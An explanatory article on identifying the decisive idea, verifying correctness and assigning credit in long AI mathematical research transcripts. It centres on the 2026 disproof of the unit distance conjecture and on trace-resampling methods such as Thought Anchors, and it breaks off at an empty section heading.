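# Finding and Verifying the Real Contribution in Long AI Research Transcripts

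## What an AI research transcript contains and what people need from it

A research transcript is the full record of an AI system's work on a research problem. It includes the text the system writes, the messages that several copies of it send one another, the programs it runs and the drafts it discards. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, and the transcripts of that work are far too long for anyone to read in full. People who receive a transcript, or only the finished result, want to find the new idea, establish whether the result is right and decide who deserves credit. The clearest cases come from mathematics, because people can check results more strictly there than in most other fields.

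### How models and groups of agents work

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the question and on everything the model has written so far. Letting a model write before it answers helps because it can use the intermediate results it has written down, much as a person doing long multiplication uses the partial products on the paper. The text a model writes before its final answer is its reasoning trace, a term now used almost interchangeably with "chain of thought". *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a study of reasoning traces, says they became common through work from 2021 and 2022 on "chain-of-thought prompting", in which the user told the model to think step by step. Laboratories soon began to train models to reason this way. OpenAI did so with its o1 models, released in September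 2024, and *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* noted at the time that users could not see the reasoning steps.

A trace on a hard problem reads more like a notebook than a proof, with guesses, calculations and fresh starts. One example is a model's work on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 the model, at OpenAI, overturned the answer that most experts had believed for 80 years. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* puts its output at "hundreds of pages", which is a journalist's round figure. Alon, Bloom and colleagues discuss an edited version of the trace in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. One of these nine mathematicians, Arul Shankar, saw the model run quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics before settling on one. Another,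 Timothy Gowers, wondered whether a lot of additional thought goes on behind each step the model writes down. If so, even a complete trace would leave out part of the work.

The record grows much faster when many agents work together. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as running code or looking up papers, and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company used agents to study whether the equations of fluid motion can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. OpenAI divided the agents into groups and let them exchange messages within a group. It asked some groups to prove that infinite speeds cannot arise and others to prove that they can. It later used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and fed them back as new prompts. The group that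 found the solution had received such prompts. It had around 10,000 agents running at once and reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person reading nonstop would need more than 700 years to finish. The total averages about 48,000 tokens per message, so unless the messages were enormous, most of what the agents wrote was never sent, and even a full log of their messages would miss most of the transcript. Repeating the search instead would be expensive. OpenAI used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems it tried, and Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that this many would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one OpenAI used.

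Agents can also share results without much conversation. Dozens of Claude agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, helped to build. The platform keeps one tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. When an agent proves a statement, others can use it to prove harder ones. The platform also records which theorems depend on which in a dependency graph, so a reader can trace a result back to the theorems it rests on. Anthropic reports that the agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. The other 800 or so were true but unnecessary, and nobody could have identified them by examining each theorem on its own.

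### Conjectures, proofs and proof assistants

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe but have not proved. In 1946, Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a line, spaced one unit apart, give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. Larger grids with carefully chosen spacing do a little better. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than those grids, so the number of pairs grows only barely faster than the number of points. Failing to find a better arrangement, even for 80 years, does not prove the conjecture.

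A proof shows that a statement is true through a chain of steps from agreed starting points, where each step follows from what came before. For example, any two even numbers can be written as 2*a* and 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(*a* + *b*), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. This covers every pair of even numbers, which no amount of trying examples could do. Disproving a general claim can be easier, since one counterexample is enough. But Erdős's conjecture concerned how fast the number of unit distances can grow with the number of points, *n*, so OpenAI (2026) needed an infinite family of counterexamples. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's proof gives arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number.

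Proofs that people write for one another skip steps that any trained reader can fill in. A proof assistant is software that checks a proof written in a formal language, where no step can be skipped. This is partly why formal proofs grow so long. The one for Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. In these cases, mathematicians mostly use Lean, together with Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics already written in Lean. A small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this check far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. But people still have to make sure that the formal statement Lean checked is faithful, meaning that it expresses the theorem they had in mind.

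The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers until November 2026, shows how unequal the two jobs can be. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says the proof is 17 million lines long. It fills 175,187 files. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two of those files contain the whole claim, while the other 175,185 support it.

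### What laboratories release, and what they keep

The trace and the proof serve different purposes. A proof only has to justify a statement, and most proofs leave out how anyone arrived at it and the attempts that failed. For example, the unit distance proof builds a tower of larger and larger number systems, and the model chose a type of tower based on the number 3, although one based on 2 is slightly simpler to write down. Alon and colleagues could not find the reason in the proof, but they found a line in the edited trace about "nuisances" that affect the towers based on 2 and disappear for 3. The choice doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but the reason for it would interest someone who wants to learn how the model works.

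Outsiders rarely get the original trace. For the unit distance result, OpenAI published a proof, the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, and an "abridged version" of the chain of thought. An abridged trace is a shortened or rewritten version that a laboratory releases instead of the original. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* describes this one as a "rewritten summary", and Scientific American reports that no external expert had seen the original output. The model generated the mathematics in one go, but people then worked with Codex on the exposition in the file that mathematicians call the "AI proof".

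This limits what anyone can conclude about the search. Shankar remarks that a significant majority of the model's thoughts went into looking for a counterexample, when most experts would have tried to prove the conjecture. He may well be right, but he read the edited text, and only OpenAI knows whether the editing changed the proportions. The abridged trace also shows only a run that worked, not the failures. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* reports, based on a chart by OpenAI, that the model solves the problem only about half the time even with the largest budget. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing at Leiden University, objected that the company had also withheld its methods, prompts, training data and the computing power it used.

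Ordinary users face the same restriction. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that the visible reasoning of OpenAI and Claude models did not get longer when the actual reasoning did, which suggests that users receive only a summary.

Other releases left different gaps. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI shared a write-up and a Lean formalization, but gave only totals for the agents' messages. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found the Riemann proof with Claude, released the Lean code with a short statement and no conventional write-up. Within a day, Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the University of Waterloo's servers had checked every file without an error. A readable account was taking longer, and the 265-page guide that Rubinstein posted the following day still left central parts of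 the argument unproved.

### The main events of 2026

- **20 May:** OpenAI announces the disproof of the unit distance conjecture.
- **2 June:** A group of mathematicians publishes the Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines on AI in mathematics.
- **July:** Alpöge announces a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports.
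- **August:** Anthropic publishes a result by Claude on the Riemann zeta function, the object that the Riemann hypothesis is about.
- **8 September:** OpenAI publishes its Navier–Stokes solution, and a dispute over credit begins.
- **9 September:** DAPLab describes its part in the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.
- **20 November:** Alpöge releases the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certify it the next day.
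- **25 November:** Rubinstein records a shortened version of the Lean proof.

### Which step mattered, whether the result is correct, and whose it is

These are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse, especially when a laboratory announces a correct proof, a brilliant idea and its own model's success in the same paragraph. Suppose that a model writes a trace of 200 steps about a conjecture in geometry. The first 150 steps are abandoned attempts. Step 151 introduces a new idea, turning the problem into one about whole numbers. The last 49 steps are routine calculation, and the finished proof consists of steps 151 to 200.

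A decisive step is an idea or move without which the model would not have reached the result. In the argument, that is step 151, since any competent mathematician could supply the calculations that follow. But the search may have depended on attempt 140, which the finished proof does not mention. Perhaps that attempt failed in a way that pointed towards whole numbers, and without that failure the model would never have got to step 151.

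Knowing this does not establish whether the proof is right. If step 187 divides by a quantity that can be zero, the proof fails, however good the idea at step 151 was. Checking the proof doesn't identify the idea either, because a proof assistant that accepts all 50 steps treats step 151 the same as step 187. A mathematician who wants to know what is new still has to look for it.

Neither answer settles whose result it is. The model may have taken the idea from an old paper in its training data, or the person who wrote the prompt may have suggested whole numbers. The proof would still be correct and step 151 would still be decisive, but someone else would have a claim to the result. Something similar happened with the unit distance proof. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the mathematicians who examined it, accepted the argument but objected that the model's paper did not cite closely related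 earlier work.

Real searches can be messier than the invented one. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that, in the work behind Anthropic's August result, Claude went through 650 unsuccessful ideas before it coordinated about 60 subagents, and that it generated 31 million tokens in all. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then studied Claude's paper to understand what was new and how it related to earlier research, while another Anthropic employee worked with Claude on a Lean version to establish that the result was correct.

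## The step that makes a proof work

A step is decisive if an expert who had the rest of the proof, a good library and plenty of time to calculate would still be stuck without it. Most steps in a proof are not decisive. The expert can look up a known theorem, even if the proof depends on it, and can redo a routine calculation, even if it runs for pages. Some steps are unnecessary because something simpler would have worked.

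OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is a good test case because experts have read an edited trace as well as the proof, and several of them have reworked the argument in different ways. If a step appears in every version and nobody could have looked it up, it is probably the decisive one.

### Erdős's grid

Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid, shrunk until one especially common distance became 1. In a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, two points *a* across and *b* up from each other are $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ apart. The distance $\sqrt{5}$ arises in eight ways (one across and two up, two across and one down, and so on). The distance $\sqrt{65}$ arises in 16 ways, because 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49.

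The extra ways come from Gaussian integers, the numbers $a+bi$ where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Each one describes a move across the grid, and multiplying it by its conjugate, $a-bi$, gives $a^2+b^2$, the square of the move's length. Some ordinary primes split into a conjugate pair, such as $5=(2+i)(2-i)$ and $13=(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Multiplying one factor from each of these pairs gives a move of length $\sqrt{65}$, for example $(2+i)(3+2i)=4+7i$. Each further prime that splits doubles the number of choices, so if *m* is a product of *t* different primes that split, there are $4\cdot 2^t$ moves of length $\sqrt{m}$.

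The grid must be roughly $\sqrt{m}$ wide, so it needs about *m* points, and each new prime multiplies *m* by that prime. Once the small primes run out, each doubling multiplies the number of points by a larger factor than the last. Erdős's grid ends up with about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ unit distances, and the extra exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With *c* = log 2, about the best this method allows, the extra exponent is 0.13 when *n* has a hundred digits and 0.06 when it has a hundred thousand. Erdős believed that no arrangement could keep the extra exponent above a fixed positive number as *n* grows. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved in 1984 that the number of unit distances never exceeds a constant times $n^{4/3}$. According to *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a web page that tracks the records, nobody has lowered that exponent since.

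### The new move

A number field extends the fractions by adding roots of polynomials. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one member, which is two for $a+bi$ and four for $a+bi+c\sqrt{3}+di\sqrt{3}$. In a field of degree *D*, a single prime can split into as many as *D*/2 conjugate pairs. One prime can then give $2^{D/2}$ choices, compared with two in the Gaussian integers.

The mathematician Terence Tao calculates the gain from this in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. If *t* primes, each of size about *T*, all split fully, there are about $2^{Dt/2}$ moves of the right length, and the construction needs about $n=T^{Dt/2}$ points. Each point therefore has about $n^{\log 2/\log T}$ neighbours at unit distance, whatever the degree.

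Erdős kept the degree at 2, so he could reach a larger *n* only by using more primes. This made *T* grow, and the gain in the exponent faded. The decisive step in the model's proof is to let the degree grow instead, while holding fixed the primes and a bound on the size of the numbers. *T* and the gain then stay constant as *n* grows.

Shankar splits the step into two changes: fixing a prime while varying the field, and letting the field's degree grow without limit. Number theorists who study the statistics of fields often make the first change, but the second is much less common, especially in a problem set in a fixed dimension such as the plane. Mathematicians have already begun to reuse the step. Tao reports that Pohoata calls it "vertical amplification", as opposed to the "horizontal amplification" of adding more primes.

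### Two lemmas that turn the move into a proof

Tao's estimate is deliberately optimistic. In a large field, some of the choices do not correspond to actual numbers, and the field's integers may be so sparse that too few fall in a given region. Alon and colleagues control both losses with two lemmas, which they call the key novelty.

Their field has degree 2*f* and contains *i*. Each of its numbers can be read as a complex number in *f* essentially different ways, depending on which root each symbol stands for ($\sqrt{3}$ can be positive or negative). These *f* readings are the coordinates of a point in *f*-dimensional complex space, where the field's integers form a lattice (a regular grid). The field is also a CM field, so a number that has absolute value 1 in one reading has absolute value 1 in all of them.

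The first lemma converts a suitable lattice into points in the plane. Three quantities describe the lattice:

- *u* measures the supply of unit moves: at least $u^f$ lattice points have absolute value 1 in every coordinate.
- *δ* measures separation: any two lattice points differ by at least *δ* in some coordinate.
- *v* measures sparseness: each cell of the lattice has volume at most $(v\delta^2)^f$.

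Slide the lattice into a favourable position, take every point whose coordinates all have absolute value at most *R* (where *R* is at least 2), and keep just one coordinate of each. The result is a set *P* of points in the plane. The separation limits how many there can be:

$$|P| \le \left(\frac{9R^2}{\delta^2}\right)^f$$

An average over all positions of the lattice shows that some position puts at least $(\pi(R-1)^2/v\delta^2)^f$ points in the slightly smaller region of radius *R* − 1. Starting from any of these, a unit move shifts each coordinate by exactly 1 and so lands on another point of the set. Since *R* − 1 is at least *R*/2, the number of unit distances, *ν*(*P*), satisfies

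$$2\nu(P) \ge \left(\frac{\pi u R^2}{4v\delta^2}\right)^f$$

Dividing the second bound by the first leaves $(\pi u/36v)^f$, which exceeds 1 exactly when $u>36v/\pi$. Taking logarithms then gives the exponent:

$$\frac{\log 2\nu(P)}{\log |P|} \ge \frac{\log(\pi u R^2/4v\delta^2)}{\log(9R^2/\delta^2)} > 1$$

The dimension *f* has cancelled. If *u*, *v* and *δ* stay fixed as *f* grows, the middle expression remains a constant above 1 while the point sets grow without limit, which contradicts Erdős's conjecture.

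The second lemma supplies the unit moves. In large fields, numbers can factor into primes in more than one way, so number theorists instead factor ideals, which are generalised numbers that always factor uniquely. Ideals that correspond to actual numbers are called "principal". The class number *h* is the number of classes the ideals fall into, and it equals 1 when every ideal is principal.

Suppose one ordinary prime splits into *f* conjugate pairs of prime ideals. Choose a whole number *k*, and for each pair divide *k* factors between the two partners, which can be done in *k* + 1 ways. This produces $(k+1)^f$ different ideals in only *h* classes, so some class contains at least $(k+1)^f/h$ ideals. Dividing one ideal in that class by another gives an actual number *α*. Dividing *α* by its conjugate gives a number of absolute value 1, just as $(2+i)/(2-i)=(3+4i)/5$ does among the Gaussian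 numbers. Different ideals give different unit moves, so there are at least $(k+1)^f/h$ such moves.

Everything now depends on *h* and *v*, and both depend on the discriminant, a whole number that measures how sparsely the field's integers lie. The discriminant must not grow faster than a fixed number raised to the power of the degree. An infinite class field tower guarantees this. It is an endless sequence of fields, each inside the next, in which only a fixed list of primes "ramify", or acquire repeated factors. Only those primes contribute to the discriminant. In the example that Alon and colleagues give, the list is 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and adjoining *i* adds 2. The product of all seven is *r* = 510,510. At every level of the tower, *v* can be *r*/2 and *h* is at most $r^{2f}$. That makes *u* equal to $(k+1)/r^2$, so the condition $u>36v/\pi$ becomes $k+1>18r^3/\pi$. Since *k* can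 be any size, they can choose one large enough, about 7.6 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

The tower must also be infinite, and 101, the prime chosen to supply the moves, must split at every level. The proof uses a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich about the tower's symmetry group. If the group has *d* generators and at most $d^2/4$ relations, it is infinite, and so is the tower. This group has five generators, which allows 6.25 relations. It starts with at most five relations, and forcing 101 to split adds one more, so it has at most six and the tower is infinite.

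This version gives an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. The gain is so small because *k* only just satisfies the condition and because the unit moves have a common denominator of $101^{2k}$, a number with about three billion billion digits. It is still enough for the disproof, which needs only a fixed gain above zero. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) sharpened every step and reached 1.014114. He allowed more general lattices, replaced the class number with the smaller relative class number, and let the chosen primes split less than completely. By July, Tao gave the record as 1.03583. Although the gain differs enormously between versions, all three let the degree grow while the primes stay fixed.

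### Where the idea appears in the trace

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* reaches number fields within a few pages. By then the model has tried projecting a high-dimensional cube into the plane, which gives only about *n* log *n* unit distances, and has found that roots of unity do no better than the grid. It then writes that the enormous degree of some algebraic examples might be "a source of possible counterexamples". This remark identifies only the general area of the proof. On the same pages, the model expresses doubt that a prime with many factors would help, since the other drawbacks of a large field might cancel the benefit.

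Shankar singles out the paragraph beginning "Suppose optimistically that", which comes a little over a third of the way through. Just before it, the model rejects higher degree because a prime *p* with *d* factors gives $2^d$ choices but puts $p^d$ in the denominators, so *d* cancels. The optimistic paragraph relies on the same cancellation. If a fixed prime splits completely at every degree, there are about $p^d$ points with $2^d$ unit moves from each, and the gain of log 2/log *p* is "still a fixed power". The arithmetic is almost the same, but the argument now requires only that the ratio stay constant as the degree rises, not that it improve.

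The paragraph introduces the idea, but it is not a correct step of the proof. It assumes that all the prime ideals involved are principal, which the model could not prove and the finished proof does not need. A reader who searched the trace for the first valid statement of the key lemma would have missed this paragraph.

The model soon calls this supposition "the trap". Its first approach relies on many of its ideals being principal, but it then notes that counting guarantees only that some class contains many ideals, not that the principal class does. It fixes this by dividing the ideals in that crowded class by one another, as in the second lemma. It also finds that it has been choosing the field and the split primes in the wrong order. Choosing the primes first and then a field to suit them makes the discriminant grow too fast. If it chooses the field first, the primes may be extremely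 large, but their size only reduces the final gain.

Shankar describes the work after the optimistic paragraph as quite methodical. That fits the overall direction of the search better than its details. In the edited text, the model fixes the class problem, returns to the faulty version a page later, and fixes it again several pages after that.

### What the proof could do without

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* (2026), the paper that presents the model's proof, uses towers based on 3. Victor Wang, one of the nine mathematicians, suggested 2 instead, and the later versions use 2. Long stretches of the trace also use towers based on 2, and there the model has to check whether the fields remain "totally real", as the construction requires. With 3 it doesn't have to check, because an odd-degree symmetric extension of a totally real field is always totally real. The need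 for this check is probably one of the "nuisances" mentioned in the trace.

The other complication was the number of split primes. The model gave each prime ideal a power of one, so each conjugate pair offered only two choices. The proof therefore needed a tower in which *t* primes split, with *t* large enough for $2^t$ to outweigh the class number. This works because the number of primes that can be forced to split grows with the square of the number that ramify. Alon and colleagues call this approach "unnecessarily subtle". After reading the proof, Sawin noticed that one prime with high powers would be enough, since each pair then offers *k* + 1 choices. The model had come close to this. Its trace includes the question of why a single split prime is not already enough, and the suspicion that the class number may always keep up with the two-way choices, a problem that higher powers would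 have solved.

Which parts of the proof can be dropped depends on the goal, however. Sawin's sharper version uses a whole set of primes again, because he wanted a good exponent and not just a positive gain. Some goals don't even require the infinite towers. Tao describes a construction, found with Anthropic's Mythos model, that uses fields made from *i* and the square roots of many ordinary primes, and lets both the degree and the number of split primes grow. It yields about $n^{1+c/\log\log\log n}$ unit distances, which beats Erdős's grid and refutes the sharp form of his conjecture, an upper bound of $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$. Morrison's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* records this sharp form for a formal statement in Lean. But the construction's gain in the exponent still tends to zero, so it does not refute the weaker, better-known form. Every refutation of that form so far has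 needed towers with a bounded discriminant.

The towers are nevertheless a known ingredient. Alon and colleagues say plainly that building them is not the novel part, and they list earlier uses in coding theory and sphere packing. The counting argument in the second lemma also has a precedent, in work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, who needed only one number from it where the new proof needs a great many. (Wood's complaint about missing citations concerns earlier work of this kind.)

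The bound on the class number is closer to a routine calculation. The model returns to it repeatedly in the trace, and an extra factor of log *d* for each degree would indeed ruin the proof. But Alon and colleagues settle it with a citation, which ChatGPT helped them find. The space a step takes up in a trace is therefore a poor guide to whether the step is decisive.

### Why the obvious generalisation looked hopeless

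Alon and colleagues include Sawin's explanation of why number theorists had not tried the decisive step, even though it fits in a sentence. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one other field, keep it fixed and let the size of the numbers grow. The best tactic is then to use every split prime ideal up to some size *X*. But the prime number theorem for ideals, which estimates how many there are, has the same leading term in every field, so each field gives the same bound that Erdős found.

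The fields do differ in the smaller terms, but those oscillate, so which field does slightly better depends on *X*. Somebody who worked through fields of degree 2, 4 and 8 in this way would have seen no improvement and no trend, and so would have had no reason to try a sequence of ever larger fields. The advantage appears only when you raise the degree while keeping the primes from growing.

Sawin also shows how much the step depends on the unit distance problem, where each pair contributes a factor of 2 or more. In the distinct distances problem, which seems closely related and asks how few different distances *n* points can have, a useful prime ideal of size *N* contributes a factor of only about 1 + 1/*N*. The losses from using a larger field are similar in both problems, but these smaller factors cannot offset them.

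### Gowers's measure of difficulty

Gowers discusses a way to measure how much of a proof an expert would have to be told. The idea, which he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", came out of conversations with Jacob Loader, Marco dos Santos and Anand Tadipatri. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Here experts replace the computer and a sequence of hints replaces the program. A proof is difficult if the shortest hint sequence that would let experts reconstruct it is long.

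Length alone won't do, because an expert can always manage without a hint of *k* bits by trying all $2^k$ possibilities. Gowers therefore suggests something like

$$2^k + t$$

where *t* is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof with the hints in hand. A 10-bit sequence has 1,024 alternatives, which a determined person might get through. A 30-bit sequence has about a billion.

Gowers imagines a "hint book" in which the most common advice has the shortest codes, and proposes three hints for this proof. The first is to look for a counterexample, which takes one bit if the only alternative is to look for a proof. The second is to generalise the best known construction, which he thinks would lead an expert fairly quickly from the Gaussian integers to larger fields containing *i*. He does not work in algebraic number theory, so he asked Sawin what should come next. Sawin suggested trying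 number fields of increasing degree while using prime ideals of bounded norm (the norm is the size of an ideal).

Sawin's hint is almost exactly the decisive step. The measure therefore offers another way to identify such a step, as the hint whose absence would lengthen the reconstruction most. Sawin doubted, though, that his hint would reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise. Gowers, who admits that he is "speculating wildly", still guesses that the whole sequence of hints is fairly short. He also guesses that it is shorter than the one an expert would have needed for Guth and Katz's solution of the distinct distances problem, which used several surprising ideas.

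Gowers raises most of the objections himself. A short hint can be very surprising. He had thought a little about the unit distance problem, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. If an expert gives the conjecture a 95% chance of being true, a one-bit hint that it is false conveys more than four bits of information. The measure also depends on how motivated the expert is and on what counts as an exercise. It leaves out the time needed to explore the tree of possible hints, which seems the most serious omission here. Adding $2^k$ to *t* assumes that a wrong hint takes almost no time to rule out. If each wrong hint takes a month of work before it visibly fails, the total is closer to $2^k$ months.

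The number of hints needed also depends on which expert you imagine. Daniel Litt, who knew about class field towers, quickly convinced himself that the proof was correct. A specialist in discrete geometry would probably need another hint just to learn that such towers exist.

### Judging novelty after the fact

All these estimates come from people who had already seen the answer. Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, provides a useful check by asking why people had missed the construction. He thinks finding it took a good mathematician who was spending serious time on the problem, was trying to disprove the conjecture, believed in generalising the grid to other number fields, and knew enough class field theory to recognise that the necessary towers exist. The second and third conditions match Gowers's hints, while the other two concern who is paying attention and what they know. If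 each condition held for one good mathematician in ten, independently of the others, only one in ten thousand would meet all four, so a proof with a short hint sequence can still go undiscovered for 80 years.

Wood's view is compatible with Bloom's, though it sounds like the opposite. She believes that if experts like those behind the companion paper had met a month earlier to look for a counterexample, and had spent as long on it as they later spent on the model's proof, they would have found one. In her scenario, the experts already have the first hint and satisfy Bloom's condition about class field theory. She also says that without the model's proof, nobody would have had a particular reason to assemble such a group. Her claim may be right, but nobody can now test it with people who have read the proof.

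Tsimerman's evidence is better, because he had tried the problem beforehand. At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, he looked for a counterexample using a varying family of number fields of bounded degree. He says that increasing the degree occurred to him, but that this is a "very scary dynamic" which often doesn't work out. Anyone who tries it must decide how large the primes and the region should be and how much splitting to require, and the last choice affects whether the fields exist. So an expert already looking for a counterexample in number fields thought of the central idea and put it aside. He warns that "it's always tempting to look at a completed proof and declare it obvious". He worked on the problem only briefly, so this does not refute Wood, but it does suggest that thinking of the right hint was easier than recognising that it was worth months of effort.

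Bloom's own reactions show this temptation. On 16 April he put the problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were easy. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within a month. He was very surprised by the disproof, less so when he learned that it was a counterexample, and less again when he saw that it generalised Erdős's grid in a way that looked natural in hindsight, though the mathematics was the same throughout. Tao imagines a history in which someone finds the Mythos construction first, as a reasonable modification of the grid, and someone else later adds the towers. The decisive step would then have come in two parts, and neither would have looked so remarkable.

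What people wrote or tried before they knew the answer therefore deserves more weight than their later sense of how hard it was. Mathematicians can't forget the proof, so another way to avoid hindsight is to test an AI model trained before May 2026, whose training data doesn't include it. Running the model many times with Sawin's hint and many times without it would show how much the hint helps, at least for that model.

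## The steps that changed the course of the search

A step is decisive for the search if the system would have been much less likely to reach the result without it. The finished proof may not mention such a step. For example, the thought "try the opposite" may lead to a counterexample, but the paper needs only the counterexample. Conversely, a proof may depend on a step that the system was never likely to miss, such as a long multiplication that the model gets right every time.

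Whether a step was decisive for the search therefore depends on how much it changed the likely outcomes for the particular model being studied. Reading the proof cannot show this, so the direct test is to go back to that point in the trace, run the model many times with the step and many times without it, and compare where the runs end up.

### Resampling a trace

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for single sentences. They took ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, and chose one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, the method works like this:

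1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times. Each time it writes some other sentence in that place and carries on to an answer.
2. Cut the trace just after the sentence and let the model continue another 100 times.
3. From the first batch, discard the continuations whose new sentence means much the same as the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two batches.

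The third step uses a small language model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here *S* is the original sentence, *T* is its replacement, *A* is the final answer with *S* in place, and *A*′ is the final answer without it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

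Suppose a problem has two plausible answers, 12 and 15, and 15 is right. With the sentence in place, 80 of 100 continuations reach 15. Without it, 50 of 100 do. But 40 of those 100 began with a paraphrase of the missing sentence, and 32 of the 40 reached 15. Of the 60 that began differently, only 18 did, which is 30%. The fair comparison is 30% against 80%, and the importance (with natural logarithms) is

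$$0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.8}+0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.2}\approx 0.58$$

Leaving the paraphrases in would have given 0.22. But the filter makes the estimate very noisy when the model nearly always writes the same thing at that point, because only a few continuations are left.

One of the real problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model starts towards 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. Accuracy falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model starts converting the number to decimal. The model gets 419,430, works out that this needs 19 binary digits, and notices the conflict with 20. Only at sentence 66 does it explain the conflict by the leading zero. That explanation gives the shortest correct argument, which is that five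 digits of four bits each, minus one leading zero, make 19 bits. Sentence 13 turned the search towards the right answer, but a write-up of the answer could leave out the decimal conversion.

Bogdan and colleagues also measure how one sentence affects a later one. They compare how often the later sentence, or a similar one, appears when the earlier sentence is kept and when it is replaced. In a problem about page numbers, the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the chance of several later checks by 25 to 32 percentage points. This may be the more useful measure for research, since it could test whether a failed attempt made the key idea more likely, even if the proof never mentions the attempt. An idea can also return after the sentence that introduced it is removed. A follow-up, *Thought Branches* (2025), measures this "resilience" by resampling repeatedly.

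### How the chance of success rises and falls

A related measure follows the whole trace. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, define the potential of a partial trace as the probability that the model, continuing from there, gives the right answer:

$$\text{pot}(c_{<t}) = P(y = y^* \mid x, c_{<t})$$

where *x* is the problem, $c_{<t}$ is the trace so far, *y* is the model's answer and *y*\* is the right one. They estimate it from 128 continuations. If 32 of them are correct before a passage and 96 after it, the passage has raised the potential from 25% to 75%.

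They divided each trace into 20 pieces and looked for sudden changes in the potential. An "insight" is a piece that raises the potential by more than 40 percentage points, and a "tangent" is a drop of at least 30 points over one or more pieces. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, 36% to 62% of correct traces contained an insight and 5% to 41% contained a tangent, depending on the model. In all six models, more than half of the correct traces had a drop of more than 10 points. In 20% of the correct traces from the smallest non-reasoning model, the potential was still below 5% shortly before the end, which usually meant that the model had made a lucky guess.

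Bachmann and colleagues prove that the potential rises on average along traces that end correctly. Part of this rise comes from selecting only those traces. Across all traces, the average stays flat, because the potential at any point already averages over everything that might follow. Someone who reads only the trace that worked will therefore see steady progress that is partly luck.

The jumps are often in places where a person would not look, because they show where the model often fails, which may not be where a mathematician would. One problem gives a walker's total time at two different speeds, including a stop at a coffee shop, and asks for her time at a third. When a small Qwen model sets up the equations and solves them for the speed, the potential hardly rises. It rises sharply when the model substitutes the speed back in to find the length of the stop, which most people would find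 the easiest part. In another trace, the last jump comes at the word "corresponding". Without that word, the model tends to drift into needless calculation and get the wrong values.

Some of the useful content carries over between models. Weaker models solved problems they had previously failed when given the first 20% of a stronger model's trace. This resembles Gowers's test of a hint sequence, with a weaker model in place of the expert, although the first 20% of a trace contains much more than a hint.

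### The kinds of step that matter

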